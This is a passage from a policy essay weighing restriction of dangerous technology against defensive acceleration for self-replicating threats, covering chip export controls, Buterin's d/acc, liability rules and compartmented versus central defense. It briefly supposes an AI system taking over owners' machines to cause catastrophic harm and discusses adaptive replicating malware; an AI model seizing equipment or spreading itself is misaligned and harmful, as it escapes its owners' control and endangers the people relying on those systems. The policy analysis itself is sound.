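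R depends on the replicator and on the whole population of hosts it can reach, so it makes more sense to assess harm and containment for that population than for a pair of opponents. Attackers still differ in skill, budget and fear of infecting themselves, and these differences affect how likely a release is. There is no universal offense-defense balance, but the usual alternative of studying one pair of opponents at a time is too narrow for a contagious attack.

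### What each test would have governments buy

Under the total-cost test, protection is worth buying as long as another dollar spent on it prevents more than a dollar of expected losses, including losses in other countries. The containment test puts more weight on getting whole networks below the threshold, so it can lead to a different decision.

Suppose R is 2 in two separate networks of equal size, and a defender can afford to protect 30 percent of all hosts. Spreading the protection evenly lowers R to 1.4 in both networks. Putting it all into one network lowers R there to 0.8 and leaves it at 2 in the other. A defender who wants to contain as many networks as possible would choose the second plan. But if large outbreaks happen wherever R is above 1, the worm infects about 40 percent of all hosts under that plan, compared with 36 percent under the even one.

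The response-time test favors sensors, spare manufacturing capacity and permission to act without waiting for a meeting. It also lets us compare them by the number of doublings each one prevents.

If the aim is to avoid the worst loss, it makes sense to restrict the most dangerous designs and divide large networks. Governments should also prepare for containment to fail. Respirators for power and water workers might hardly change R, but they could prevent an epidemic from causing a collapse.

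### Restricting the means to make a first copy

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that societies should spread technology with both peaceful and harmful uses widely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. The paper would restrict AI systems that could help someone make a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure.

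The paper relies partly on the response-time argument about pathogens. For infrastructure, it cites software that operators leave unpatched for years or even decades. They may be unable to interrupt a service, the developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may need the old version. The paper accepts that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient.

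The proposed controls resemble those on nuclear materials. Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a license that names the recipient, and the chips could check their own location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft. AI companies would block dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens. These controls are meant to stop terrorists and small rogue states, while the great powers would deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The paper rejects both a lack of restrictions and a single government project to build superintelligence, which rivals would have good reason to attack.

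The case for restriction is strong when very few people can make the first copy, as with mirror bacteria, because preventing one release can then prevent all the harm. But partial success may be worth less than for ordinary weapons. If ten groups plan to release the same pathogen this year and the authorities stop nine, the tenth can still infect nearly as many people as all ten would have. If the releases would have been decades apart, stopping nine prevents most of the harm.

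Restrictions on AI also weaken with time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If costs fell as fast for a dangerous $100 million model, it would cost about $500,000 four years later. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of the largest developers to work for a time, and governments should use that time to prepare defenses. Controls on advanced chips would also not stop a small model from spreading through TV boxes.

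Bostrom suggests narrower controls, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Protection against every possible invention of this kind would require constant worldwide surveillance, although Bostrom stops short of recommending it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. This doubt is reasonable for technology in general but less convincing for contagious pathogens, since laboratories keep getting cheaper and more capable.

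### Spreading defensive technology

Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he introduced in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It means speeding up technology that protects people, especially if it works without a powerful central authority. Buterin objects to giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. He also argues that good defenses support freedom. Switzerland's mountains helped it keep a very decentralized government, and clean indoor air could remove the need for stay-at-home orders.

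Balvi, a fund that began with a windfall of donated cryptocurrency, already supports part of this program. It pays for work on far-UVC, air filters, vaccines and cheap tests, and requires the projects to be open source.

Buterin was especially persuaded by the criticism that advanced AI might arrive before the defenses are ready. His response in *d/acc* includes legal liability and, if that isn't enough, a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. He considers both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. His position is therefore closer to that of *Superintelligence Strategy* than their slogans suggest. Both would accept controls on chips, but Buterin wants the same limits for everyone, while *Superintelligence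 Strategy* mainly aims to keep the chips away from rogue actors.

One of Buterin's liability proposals would make owners liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This rule would apply directly to replicators. In the billion-host example, a $1,000 fine for each machine that an owner's machine infects would raise voluntary coverage from about 47 to 49 percent and halve the size of an outbreak, to about 26 million hosts. If the money went to the next victim instead, it would not have this effect, because the average infected owner would receive as much as they paid. Either rule would require investigators to work out which machine infected which.

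### The case against relying on defensive technology

In 2026, critics of defensive acceleration described an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders. Its neighbor has a contagious weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls make that less likely, so a purely defensive project makes an attack more attractive. If the walls reduce the neighbor's expected losses from $40 billion to $400 million, they remove 99 percent of the cost that deterred it from attacking.

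Defensive tools can also help attackers directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds vulnerabilities, which either side can use. According to the report, how to steer the balance toward safety is an open question.

Other critics object to Buterin's historical argument that later technology often fixes the problems of earlier technology, as happened with smog and the ozone layer. They say those problems took decades to develop, so people had time to respond, and a replicator may not give them that time.

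People also have to use the defenses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's encouraging result about high levels of investment applies only if companies invest. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI does not. It also argues that a decisive loss in one area, such as biosecurity, could cause defenses in every other area to fail.

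These criticisms refute the claim that innovation can replace diplomacy, intelligence work and policing. They are much weaker as objections to air filters and respirators, which are hard to use as weapons. The critics consider some defensive work in biology very promising. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a specialist in AI and biology called defensive acceleration the most robust approach. The specialist considered access controls useful but insufficient, and doubted that safeguards in AI models would remain effective in the long term.

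Restriction and defense work best together because their effects multiply. If restrictions prevent 90 percent of releases and better defenses reduce the expected harm from each remaining release by 90 percent, total expected harm falls by 99 percent.

### Central and distributed protection

Replication gives central authorities some advantages. They can pay for protection that owners would not buy for themselves and act quickly across a whole population, as Microsoft did by turning on automatic updates. Small organizations without security staff depend on this help.

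But a central defender can fail everywhere at once. Buterin warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 was airborne. A faulty or hijacked update could reach every machine that accepts it. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021) describes a similar danger in immune responses, where inflammation near a wound helps kill bacteria but the same signals throughout the body can cause fatal septic shock.

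Suppose a central defender has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and a failure means losing everything. The alternative is 100 equal compartments, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing each year. The compartments lose five times as much on average, but their chance of losing at least 15 percent of the total in one year is about 1 in 7,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the central defender. The total-cost test therefore favors central defense if both cost the same to run, and the worst-loss test favors compartments.

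The compartments have this advantage only if they are independent. If they all use the same software and one flaw brings them all down, there is a 5 percent chance of losing everything, which is worse than central defense on both tests. The boundaries also have to keep failures from spreading. If a failure has a 0.5 percent chance of crossing to each of the other compartments, the average loss roughly doubles. At 2 percent, an outbreak that doesn't die out early reaches about four fifths of the compartments.

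Compartments are especially useful against attacks that learn as they spread. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malicious software that adapts to defenses, recommends dividing networks, limiting outgoing traffic and detecting machines that scan for targets. These measures give each copy fewer attempts per hour and less time before defenders remove it. If they halve both, the copy gets a quarter as many chances to learn.

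Central authorities are therefore most useful for jobs that benefit everyone and that few others will pay for, such as finding new threats, developing patches and vaccines, and guarding the most dangerous designs. Local defenders should keep the ability to disconnect, run different systems and refuse a bad update. This independence can slow their response to a spreading worm, because an organization's machines stay vulnerable while it checks a patch.
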